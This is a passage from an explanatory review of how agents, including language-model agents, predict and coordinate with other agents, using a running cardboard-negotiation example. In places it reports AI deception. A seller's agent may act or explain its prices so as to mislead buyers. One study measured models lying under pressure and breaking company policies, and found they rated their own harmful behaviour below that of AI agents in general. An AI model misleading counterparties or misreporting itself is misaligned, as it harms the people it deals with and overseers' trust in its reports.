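According to Albrecht and Stone, the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume that the observed agent does not know about the observer. The seller's agent in the example does know about the buyer, and may choose its actions to mislead it. A seller that is testing the buyer can make the two-pallet offer by sending one extra message, and the buyer becomes 77 per cent sure that the seller is clearing stock. If the buyer realises that sellers with either goal would make the offer equally often, the offer is no longer evidence of the goal and the probability goes back to 50 per cent. Actions are better evidence of a goal when an agent without that goal would lose a lot by taking them.

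An agent can also use its knowledge of the observer to make its goal easier to infer. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström propose a method for choosing plans that best distinguish an agent's true goal from other goals the observer might suspect, with uses such as human-robot teams in mind. A wholesaler that really is clearing stock could also benefit if a buyer that understands its goal is more likely to order extra pallets.

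### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent values it. Inverse planning, developed by Chris Baker and colleagues, works out how a roughly rational agent would act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each goal is from the agent's actions. Both approaches need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(bV), where V is the action's value to the agent and b is a positive constant. The agent is therefore more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

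In the round-ten example, the buyer is at 95 euros and the seller at 100. Suppose the seller's agent thinks the buyer is equally likely to concede or hold. If the agent's lowest acceptable price is 90, it expects to gain 5 euros by holding and 6.25 by conceding. If its lowest price is 94, it expects to gain 3 by holding and 2.25 by conceding. With b = 1, it holds with probability 0.22 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. A buyer that considered both lowest prices equally likely should therefore raise the probability of 94 to 0.75 after seeing the seller hold.

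However, a seller with a limit of 90 also prefers to hold if it thinks the buyer is more than two-thirds likely to concede. A seller that holds may therefore have a high limit, or it may have a low limit and expect the buyer to concede. The difference matters if the buyer makes a final offer of 92 the next week, because a seller with a limit of 90 should accept it and one with a limit of 94 should refuse.

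Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this ambiguity and expect it to remain except perhaps in very narrow domains. Some of it is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best. But two goals can also predict the same actions in every situation observed so far and different actions in a new one. The ambiguity therefore does the most harm to forecasts for new situations, which are the forecasts the buyer wanted when it turned to goals.

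The problem gets worse if the observer does not know how competent the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into a policy. They show that any reward function can explain any policy if the planner is suitably chosen. A seller's agent that gets high prices may want high prices and be good at getting them, want low prices and be consistently bad at getting them, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. More observation cannot show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy.

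Preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal the agent's goal either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a program that describes the agent, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as one with the true goal. An explanation in which the agent follows a fixed rule and has no goal may be simpler still.

Reversing the goal does not change the forecasts, because an agent that is terrible at getting low prices acts exactly like one that is good at getting high prices. The buyer goes wrong only if it uses the goal without the planner, for example by offering a lower price as a favour, or by expecting the wholesaler's next agent to pursue the same goal more competently. The explanation with no goal is less useful because it gives no forecast for ten pallets until somebody supplies the rule for that case. Armstrong and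 Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that it cannot get from behaviour alone. The buyer can fairly safely assume that a wholesaler's agent prefers more money to less and is reasonably good at getting it.

### Agents that plan badly

The random mistakes that Boltzmann rationality allows for tend to average out over a long record, but systematic mistakes do not. Suppose the seller's limit is 90, but a bug makes its agent plan for eleven rounds, so it holds in round ten every week. If the buyer does not know about the bug and applies the calculation above each time, every hold multiplies the odds in favour of a limit of 94 by about three. After five weeks, the odds are about 264 to 1 in favour of the wrong limit. The buyer would then correctly predict that the seller will hold in round ten, but wrongly predict that it will refuse a final offer of 92.

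Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced these errors. Researchers have built models of specific human failings, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Learning the behavioural model from data is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot reliably learn both the model and the goal from the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried learning them in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. An unfamiliar seller's agent may also make mistakes that nobody has modelled yet.

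### Reasoning about an agent that reasons about you

The seller's model of the buyer may include the buyer's expectations about the seller. Recursive reasoning handles this by assigning each agent a level. A level-0 agent does not treat the other as an agent with a model of its own. A level-1 agent assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses a best response, a level-2 agent assumes the other is at level 1, and so on.

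Suppose level-0 agents concede in round ten. Level-1 agents then hold, level-2 agents concede and level-3 agents hold. A level-2 buyer correctly predicts that a level-1 seller will hold, so it concedes and they trade at 100 euros. Two level-1 agents get no deal, because each holds in the expectation that the other will concede. A level-3 buyer would hold against a level-1 seller and lose the deal, even though it reasons more deeply than the level-2 buyer.

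Each agent in this scheme assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, which cannot be true of both. Albrecht and Stone report that Colin Camerer and colleagues fitted a related model to a large body of data on human play and found an average reasoning depth of 1.5. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues ran experiments with artificial agents, including repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, and found no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2.

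### Nested beliefs

The levels so far cover only what the agents will do, but the buyer may also be uncertain about the world, such as how full the warehouse is, and about what the seller knows. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) combines these uncertainties in the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run value. In an interactive POMDP, each state also includes a model of the other agent, which may contain that agent's own beliefs. The buyer would assign probabilities to combinations such as "the warehouse is full and the seller thinks the buyer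 is in a hurry".

The framework assumes that agents cannot directly observe or change one another's models, so the buyer can influence the seller's beliefs only by doing something the seller notices. To update its own beliefs, the buyer takes each model of the seller it considers possible and works out what such a seller would have done and seen, and how that seller would have revised its beliefs. The buyer then weights the results by how well they fit its own observations.

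Beliefs about other agents' beliefs can nest forever, and no program can compute the infinite nesting exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent treats the others as random noise in its environment, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. An agent can also consider simple models of others that have no beliefs, such as a fixed frequency of conceding or a finite automaton. An agent that stops at a fixed depth may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

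Even a limited depth requires a lot of computation. If an agent considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, this is about 100 at two levels and 100,000 at five. Each POMDP can also be hard to solve. No known algorithm solves every finite-horizon POMDP in polynomial time, and no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* presents random sampling methods that reduce computation but give only approximately optimal policies.

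Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit of modelling another agent's beliefs with a game in which two agents each face the same two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. In each step, an agent can open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for growls, which indicate the right door 85 per cent of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random, so each agent needs to predict whether the other will keep listening. In one situation with two steps left, an agent that models the other's beliefs predicts that it will listen with probability 0.966, whereas an agent that treats the other as noise always predicts 0.8. If 0.966 is correct, predicting it instead of 0.8 lowers the expected Brier score from 0.060 to 0.033. Modelling beliefs also raised the agent's expected payoff in games of three steps,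 but not in games of one step, which left no time to use the information. However, the agent already knew the other's payoffs, how well it could hear, and everything else about it except its beliefs.

### When partners reason to different depths

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much theory-of-mind levels matter when two language-model agents try to cooperate without communicating. They built agents at levels 0, 1 and 2, all from LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, and ran each pairing 30 times on each task.

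In one task, the agents chose between two options in each of 15 rounds, and both earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. They saw either the other's last choice or a count of all its past choices. In two others, the agents had to reach their own targets on a small grid without blocking each other. In the last task, they had to cook and deliver soup in a simulated kitchen. The table gives the range of average results across pairings, where better results mean more points in the choice task and fewer steps in the others.

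| Task | Levels one apart | Levels equal or two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices, last choice visible (maximum 75 points) | 75 | 0 |
| Different choices, counts visible (maximum 75 points) | 75 | 0–22 |
| Easier grid (limit 30 steps) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Narrower grid (limit 30 steps) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Kitchen (limit 100 steps) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

Pairs one level apart did far better throughout. In the choice task this is almost true by definition, because a level-1 agent is built to respond best to a level-0 agent. Every game also started with both agents making the same choice. Two level-1 agents then each expect the other to switch, so neither does, and they repeat the mistake in every round. With only two options, level-0 and level-2 agents make the same choice, so the agent only needs to find out whether its partner's level is odd or even. The grid and kitchen results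 are more informative because the agents had more ways to get around each other and still mostly failed.

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that predicts its partner's move at each of the three levels and tracks which predictions come true. One version always uses the level with the fewest errors so far. The other picks a level at random, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Both versions scored between 70 and 75 points in the choice task with partners whose level was fixed. But two copies of the first version scored 0 together, presumably because they kept switching at the same moment. Two copies of the randomising version averaged 68 points when they saw the last choice and 64 when they saw counts.

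The levels mattered less when the task was more forgiving and the agents more random. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice task, so that two of the three options would succeed, and raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. When agents saw the last choice, pairs with equal levels or levels two apart averaged 41 to 66 points, and pairs one level apart averaged 47 to 74. In the kitchen, the adaptive agents also worked with a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and classified both mostly as level 0. Across a mix of partners, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 49.

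These partners shared all their rewards, whereas the cardboard buyer and seller want different prices. If the seller holds its price every time, a buyer that adapts will learn to concede. It will then predict the seller well and pay 100 euros every week.

### Learning to infer goals and beliefs

The methods above need somebody to specify how agents reason. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to have a neural network learn this from the behaviour of many agents. The network, ToMnet, has three parts. The first summarises an agent's general character from its past episodes, the second summarises its apparent state of mind in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. Training on many agents teaches the network what they have in common, so it can make reasonable forecasts about a new agent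 after little observation.

All the tests took place on small grids. In one, each agent had its own preference among four objects and moved towards one of them. Some agents were penalised heavily for moving and usually took the nearest object. After observing an agent make a single trip to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from other starting points. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet made the more cautious prediction that it would again take whatever was close.

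Another test concerned false beliefs. An agent had to visit a particular square before collecting its preferred object, and when it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent still headed for where it had last seen its preferred object. Although its input showed the whole grid, ToMnet largely predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. ToMnet did this even when its training had included no swaps. This is good evidence that a learned model can predict behaviour in a kind of situation it has never observed, although ToMnet somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent.

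A similar network could help the cardboard buyer if, for example, the wholesaler's agent had not yet heard that a competitor had cut its prices. But like other trained networks, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it had trained on. Its input also included everything that happened, and it did not have to act. A version that explicitly reported agents' beliefs needed training data in which the agents had revealed those beliefs, and a stranger's agent does not have to reveal its own.

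Later work has addressed some of these limits. *ToMCAT (2025)* extends ToMnet to teams, with a single model that can predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. Cuzzolin lists a version with added memory, experiments in which all the agents learn to model one another, and systems that combine inverse planning with language models. Cuzzolin also argues that researchers still lack a formal definition of what they are trying to build.

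Cuzzolin proposes that when a machine has no evidence yet about another agent, it should start by simulating that agent with its own reasoning. The buyer's agent would work out what it would do if it had a warehouse full of cardboard and received a request for ten pallets. This prediction is more likely to be right if the two agents run on similar models.

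## How well do language models predict other agents, and how predictable are they?

A buyer's agent that runs on a language model can try any of these methods by reasoning in words. Bargaining well, forecasting the seller's next move, and working out what the seller believes (for example, that the buyer is in a hurry) are separate abilities. A buyer that refuses to raise its offer each week gets excellent prices from a seller that always gives in, without predicting anything. A buyer can also forecast a concession by counting how often the seller has conceded before, without knowing what the seller believes.

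### Separating play, forecasts and beliefs

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured the three abilities separately in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. Language models played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each kind of opponent, without knowing which kind they faced.

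The opponents were programs. Some followed simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Others learned how often the model chose each place, or predicted how such a learner would behave. Because the researchers had the programs' code, they knew the true probability of every move and each program's prediction of the model's move. This let them score a forecast by its squared distance from the true probability, the (p − q)² part of the expected Brier score.

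Good play in this game does not require accurate forecasts. If the opponent chooses the left place with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 leads to the right reply, while the closer forecast of 0.45 leads to the wrong one. After Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on examples of good moves, its average result against a program that reasoned at the second level rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, which also learned to write out a prediction before moving, improved in both roles too, but its forecasts on six short recorded matches had an average error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always forecasting 0.5.

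Training directly on the true probabilities worked better, reducing the model's error from 0.081 to 0.010, as long as the model also received a description of the opponent's type and settings. On a fresh set of matches, removing this description, which the cardboard buyer never gets, raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples partly reversed this increase, but made forecasts of the simplest learner worse.

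GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, could do the reasoning when given a program's exact rules. It calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. It was much less accurate when it had to infer everything from the moves. Over 24 recorded matches, its forecast error was 0.064 when it reported only a forecast and 0.059 when it also reported the program's beliefs, a difference that could easily be chance. Its reports of those beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from always answering 0.5.

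The researchers then told GPT-5.4 what the program actually expected it to do. This raised the share of decisions in which it chose the best available move to 96.3 per cent, from 66.7 per cent when it relied on its own estimates of the program's beliefs. The program's actual beliefs also led to much better moves than beliefs copied from other matches, so the benefit came from their content. The test was small, with 54 decisions from six recorded matches of ten rounds, and GPT-5.4's choices had no effect on what happened next. It also takes little skill to use the opponent's beliefs in this game, because a player in either role should choose the place that the opponent does not expect. The hard part is finding out what the opponent expects, which the cardboard buyer would have to do without being told.

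OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they may be better at this. But *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) found a similar gap between play and belief. Against an opponent that moved at random, the language model identified the opponent correctly only 26 per cent of the time but played the best move with probability 0.87, because constant defection was safe against any opponent. Against tit for tat, the wrong belief hurt the model's results. When the model recognised the strategy, it learned to cooperate, but it ended up with the wrong belief in almost half the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for an opponent that always defects. The two look the same to a player that keeps defecting, so the model's own moves kept it from telling them apart.

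### Text that sounds like mind-reading

Language-model agents often write fluent accounts of what their opponents are thinking. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) studied such accounts in 20 poker sessions, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing up to 100 hands. In ten sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file from one hand to the next. In the other ten, their instructions forbade creating files. In half the sessions of each kind, the agents also received advice on poker strategy.

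Another copy of the model graded the notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (remarks about how an opponent sees the agent, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through"). With memory, the notes typically reached level 3 (conditional predictions about what an opponent's action implies), and some reached level 5. Every session without memory scored 0. Strategy advice made no clear difference to the scores.

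Lin and Hou's experiment does not establish their conclusion that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge. The grades came from the agents' notes, so an agent that could not keep notes had little chance of scoring above 0, whatever it inferred during a hand. The behaviour also did not arise entirely unprompted, because even the agents without strategy advice had instructions to track their opponents.

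The notes were also not very accurate. Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents played, and 55.4 per cent were right about the direction in which the player differed from the rest of the table. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to 68 per cent, so the result doesn't show that the agents did better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to concern players who differed more from the average. Because all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few stable differences to notice.

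The agents seemed to act on what they wrote. Those with memory followed a standard cautious strategy in 67 per cent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for those with strategy advice but no memory. One agent noted that a player called Doyle folded under pressure, then kept raising with a weak hand until Doyle folded.

Written reasoning can also be inconsistent. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down the opponent's likely move, its own best reply and its final choice. As seeker, its final choice matched its stated best reply in all 1,000 decisions, but that reply followed from its prediction in only 394, even though a seeker just has to copy the predicted move. The researchers later trained a version whose statements were consistent with each other more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than always forecasting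 0.5.

If the buyer's agent writes "the seller thinks we are desperate", this shows that the model can form such a hypothesis, but the hypothesis may be false, and it may not be the reason for the agent's next move. The buyer has to turn the hypothesis into a forecast and see whether the forecast comes true.

### Building the opponent model step by step

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, built this kind of check into an agent. Their method, structured opponent modelling, has GPT-4o draw up a diagram of how an opponent decides:

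1. After each move by the opponent, the model writes an explanation of how the situation may have led to that move.
2. It extracts intermediate steps from the explanation, such as a belief the opponent may hold, and adds them to the diagram. Steps that keep recurring stay and rare ones drop out.
3. To forecast the next move, the model works through the diagram one step at a time, using similar past cases as examples. It saves its reasoning as a new example only if the forecast was correct.

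For the cardboard seller, one path through the diagram might run from "the buyer conceded twice" to "the seller thinks the buyer is in a hurry" to "the seller holds".

The main test was a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80 per cent of the group's average wins. Cao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and tested each version against GPT-4o agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

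| Version | Average deviation of forecasts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a diagram linking observations directly to moves | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps added | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rare steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples from correct forecasts | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The intermediate steps improved forecasts by only 3.3 percentage points but more than doubled the win rate, which again shows that forecasting and winning can be only loosely connected. Across seven kinds of opponent, the full method won 53 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the best alternative, which reasoned recursively about the other players' levels. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, the full method survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the same alternative.

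A finished diagram, together with its examples, also helped weaker models. Llama-3-8B's forecasts deviated by 76.1 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and by 45.8 per cent with the diagram that GPT-4o had built. The second figure is still slightly worse than GPT-4o's without a diagram.

These opponents were GPT-4o agents with different prompts, so the predictor and its opponents shared a model. The method also had five practice games before the evaluation. Cao and colleagues call the diagrams causal but acknowledge that the links come from observed behaviour and that nobody has verified them as causes. A link that only fits past behaviour could fail once the wholesaler gives its agent new instructions.

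### Forecasting a language model's answers

Language models are only moderately predictable to other models, even on simple questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 models from five families and 7,000 pairs of cases. Most questions were practical and binary, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Five predictors, four of them among the 18 models, saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a second that differed in at most two details.

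On average, the predictors were right 64 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. When they could also read that model's explanation of its first answer, they were right 70 to 82 per cent of the time. Without the explanation, predictors often wrongly expected the small change in the case to alter the answer, and correcting this error accounted for much of the gain.

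Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors read the model's explanation and still wrongly predicted its second answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive straight on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The models in this study had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a seller's agent has a reason to mislead buyers when it explains its price.

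Predictors did not consistently do better with models from their own family. Gemma 3 27B appeared to benefit more from explanations by other Gemma models, OpenAI's predictors showed no such pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash did relatively poorly with Gemini models. A buyer that starts by imagining what it would do in the seller's place, as Cuzzolin suggests, should therefore not assume that this method is reliable because they share a model family.

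### Can models predict themselves?

The model best placed to predict the seller's agent may be the one the agent runs on. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found early evidence for this. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second letter or whether it would pick the option that brings more money. Then they trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o.

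The ability was narrow, however. Models could not predict features of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge like "Are you sure?"

Later work disputes what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that a model's reports about language matched its own behaviour no better than expected, given that every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to the concepts they have learned and finds no proof that they examine their own workings. If either is right, a buyer's agent might gain some of this advantage by running on a model that behaves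 like the seller's.

The largest test so far suggests that asking a model directly is a poor way to predict its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 model configurations on nine sets of tests covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user's objections and breaking company policies. They then compared several ways of predicting the situations in which a given model would do these things more often. They scored each method by the correlation between its predictions and the model's behaviour, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relationship.

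| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
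| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seemed to reflect how AI systems generally behave, and very little that was specific to each model. Larger models were not detectably better. The models also put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When a model was given its own record from other situations, its predictions improved to a correlation of 0.19, but a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. A buyer with a good record of the seller may therefore have less need of the seller's own account.

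Other models' behaviour predicted very well which exam subjects would be hard for a model (a correlation of 0.83). It helped least with agents working under a company's policies, where prediction would matter most to the buyer. In one of those tests the correlation was −0.09, because the models differed too much for one model's behaviour to predict another's.

These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations help in predicting its behaviour, because an explanation of an answer the model has just given is easier to get right than a forecast of how often it will do something across many situations. They also found that the model's own explanations were only slightly more useful than those of an unrelated model that had given the same answers, adding about one correct forecast in a hundred.

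### Prompts, repeated runs and new versions

A model's average behaviour can be stable while its individual answers depend on small details. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the role they gave Qwen3-32B, for example from "physician" to "cardiologist", the predictors' accuracy hardly changed. But in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) changed two models' answers to a school arithmetic problem by adding one short misleading sentence. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both correctly answered 623. After the addition, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked in a separate query whether the addition would change their answer, both models said no.

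Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on questions of this kind and found limited skill that did not simply increase with general ability. They measured skill against a rule that always gives the most common answer, because otherwise a model that changes its mind in 5 per cent of cases could score 95 per cent by always predicting "no change". Training improved the scores but did not consistently make models better at predicting themselves than at predicting others.

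A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which limits how accurately anyone can predict it. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models many times to find their most likely answer to each question. Their figures imply that a predictor who always knew that answer would be right about 94 per cent of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Actual predictors were right about 81 per cent of the time for both, so most of their errors did not come from randomness. The limit would probably be lower for a long negotiation, where one unusual reply can change the rest of the exchange.

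Updating a model can invalidate what a predictor has learned about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A single version gave different answers to 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of repeated questions, so small differences between versions may be noise. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

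A language model's behaviour may change even when its dated version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how strongly its evaluations shaped their preferences. The effect was strong in eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in all eight runs in June, which used the same procedure and dated version. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation, though an exact zero in every run could also come from a fault elsewhere in the system.

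*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a model's weights, safety rules and supporting software while customers keep using the same address. It recommends that companies run automatic tests and block any update that fails. The wholesaler could do this, but the buyer can only watch the bargaining. Suppose an update lowers the seller's concession rate from seven rounds in ten to five. Even a buyer that knew both rates would need about 34 rounds on average, or more than three Mondays, before the evidence favoured the new rate by 20 to 1.

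## How should an agent act towards strangers it can only partly predict?

The buyer's agent has to act every Monday, however poor its forecasts are. The harm a poor forecast does depends largely on the other agent's goals. A wrong prediction mostly wastes time if the two agents share a goal, but the other agent can profit from the mistake if their interests conflict.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

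Suppose the cardboard arrives on a lorry with its own unloading robot, and the manufacturer's warehouse robot has to help. Both owners want the lorry emptied quickly, but the robots come from different makers and have never worked together. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), it assumes that the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer cannot control the teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively.

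Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents:

1. Draw a task, and a team from a pool of possible teammates that can do the task to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn, and record how well the team does.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams, and prefer the candidate with the higher total.

The test scores an agent by what it adds to other agents' teams, so an agent that is unremarkable alone may score highest. The result also depends on which teammates it is tested with. A warehouse robot that works well with ten makes of unloading robot may fail with an eleventh.

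A good partner also has to consider how its actions will affect its teammates. Stone and Sarit Kraus studied this with a "teacher" and a "learner" that take turns to play slot machines. The teacher knows what every machine pays on average and wants to maximise their joint winnings. The learner doesn't know that it is part of a team. It can't use the best machine, and always plays whichever of the others has paid best so far. Suppose the best machine pays 10, machine B pays 0 or 12 with equal probability, and machine C always pays 4. The learner has seen B pay 0 once, so it plays C. The teacher can play B to show the learner that it sometimes pays 12, but this costs an average of 4 compared with playing the best machine. Half the time B pays 12 and the learner switches to it, gaining an average of 2 each time it plays B instead of C. The demonstration therefore can't increase their average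 joint winnings if the learner has four or fewer turns left.

### Training with varied partners

The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it learns alongside copies of itself or a fixed partner. This tends to produce private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or pass and score nothing. He then learns the number.

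If two agents, Alice and Bob, train together, they settle on a code, such as A for 1 and B for 2, and can score 16. If Bob keeps using that code with a new Alice whose code was chosen at random, he will on average be right a quarter of the time and score −8. He would do better to pass in every round and score 0. But if he learns the new code as he plays, he can average about 13, because he knows the whole code once he has seen three of the letters decoded.

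Training with many different partners should teach Bob to do this. A common method is to train several pairs of agents separately and save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so the pool includes both beginners and experts. A new agent then practises with partners drawn from the pool. Ni and colleagues found that as the pool grew, a single agent often settled on a compromise policy that did not adapt to its partner. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse into one dominant behaviour and attributes it to training that maximises a single average score.

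How often an agent practises with each partner matters, as well as how varied the partners are. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) note that designers commonly give every partner in the pool equal weight, which makes the agent good on average for that mix only. Their method keeps shifting practice towards the mix that the agent currently handles worst. "Worst" can mean the lowest score or the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best score anyone could get with that partner. Suppose one policy for the warehouse robot unloads 10 pallets an hour with a skilled partner and 2 with a clumsy one, while a more cautious policy unloads 5 and 3. The cautious policy has the better minimum, 3 against 2. But if these are the only policies, its largest regret is 5 pallets, compared with 1 for the other policy.

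In several coordination tasks, including cooking games, Villin and colleagues' agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play or with equal weights on the training partners, even when partners adapted. The basic guarantee covers any mix of partners from the training pool, so its usefulness depends on how realistic that pool is.

### Adapting during the task

Zero-shot coordination is closely related to ad hoc teamwork. According to Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, ad hoc teamwork lets an agent adapt to its partner as they interact, whereas zero-shot coordination requires them to work well together from first contact. The two can overlap in practice. Ni and colleagues describe their work as zero-shot coordination because their agent does no further training after it meets a partner, but it does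 change its behaviour as it watches that partner.

Their method works as follows:

1. They trained a pool of ten partners, giving each small random rewards for events such as picking up a plate. This produced partners with different habits.
2. They grouped partners that could work with each other's teammates. The measure of similarity is the combined score of two pairs after they swap teammates, divided by their combined score before. If each pair scores 100 on its own, and the mixed pairs score 60 and 40, the similarity is 0.5.
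3. They trained a specialist policy for each group.
4. They trained one network per group to predict what a partner from that group intends to do next, such as fetch an onion, and another network to predict this for partners in general. During a game, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have been closest to the general network's.

The tests used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. Each game lasted 400 time steps. With ten new partners, the method equalled or beat a single generalist in six of seven kitchens when the agents saw everything, and in all seven when they saw only part of the kitchen. Its average scaled reward stayed around 0.7 to 0.8 when Ni and colleagues fixed the number of groups at two, three, four or five. When they increased the pool from 5 partners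 to 75 in the hardest kitchen, the adaptive agent improved more than the generalist, though both improved.

The new partners were more like those in the pool than a wholesaler's robot would be, because they were trained by the same method and differed only in their random rewards. They also did not deliberately switch strategy. The agent did better when it considered the whole game instead of only the last few moments, but a long memory could make it do worse with a partner that changes strategy.

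### When the team itself changes

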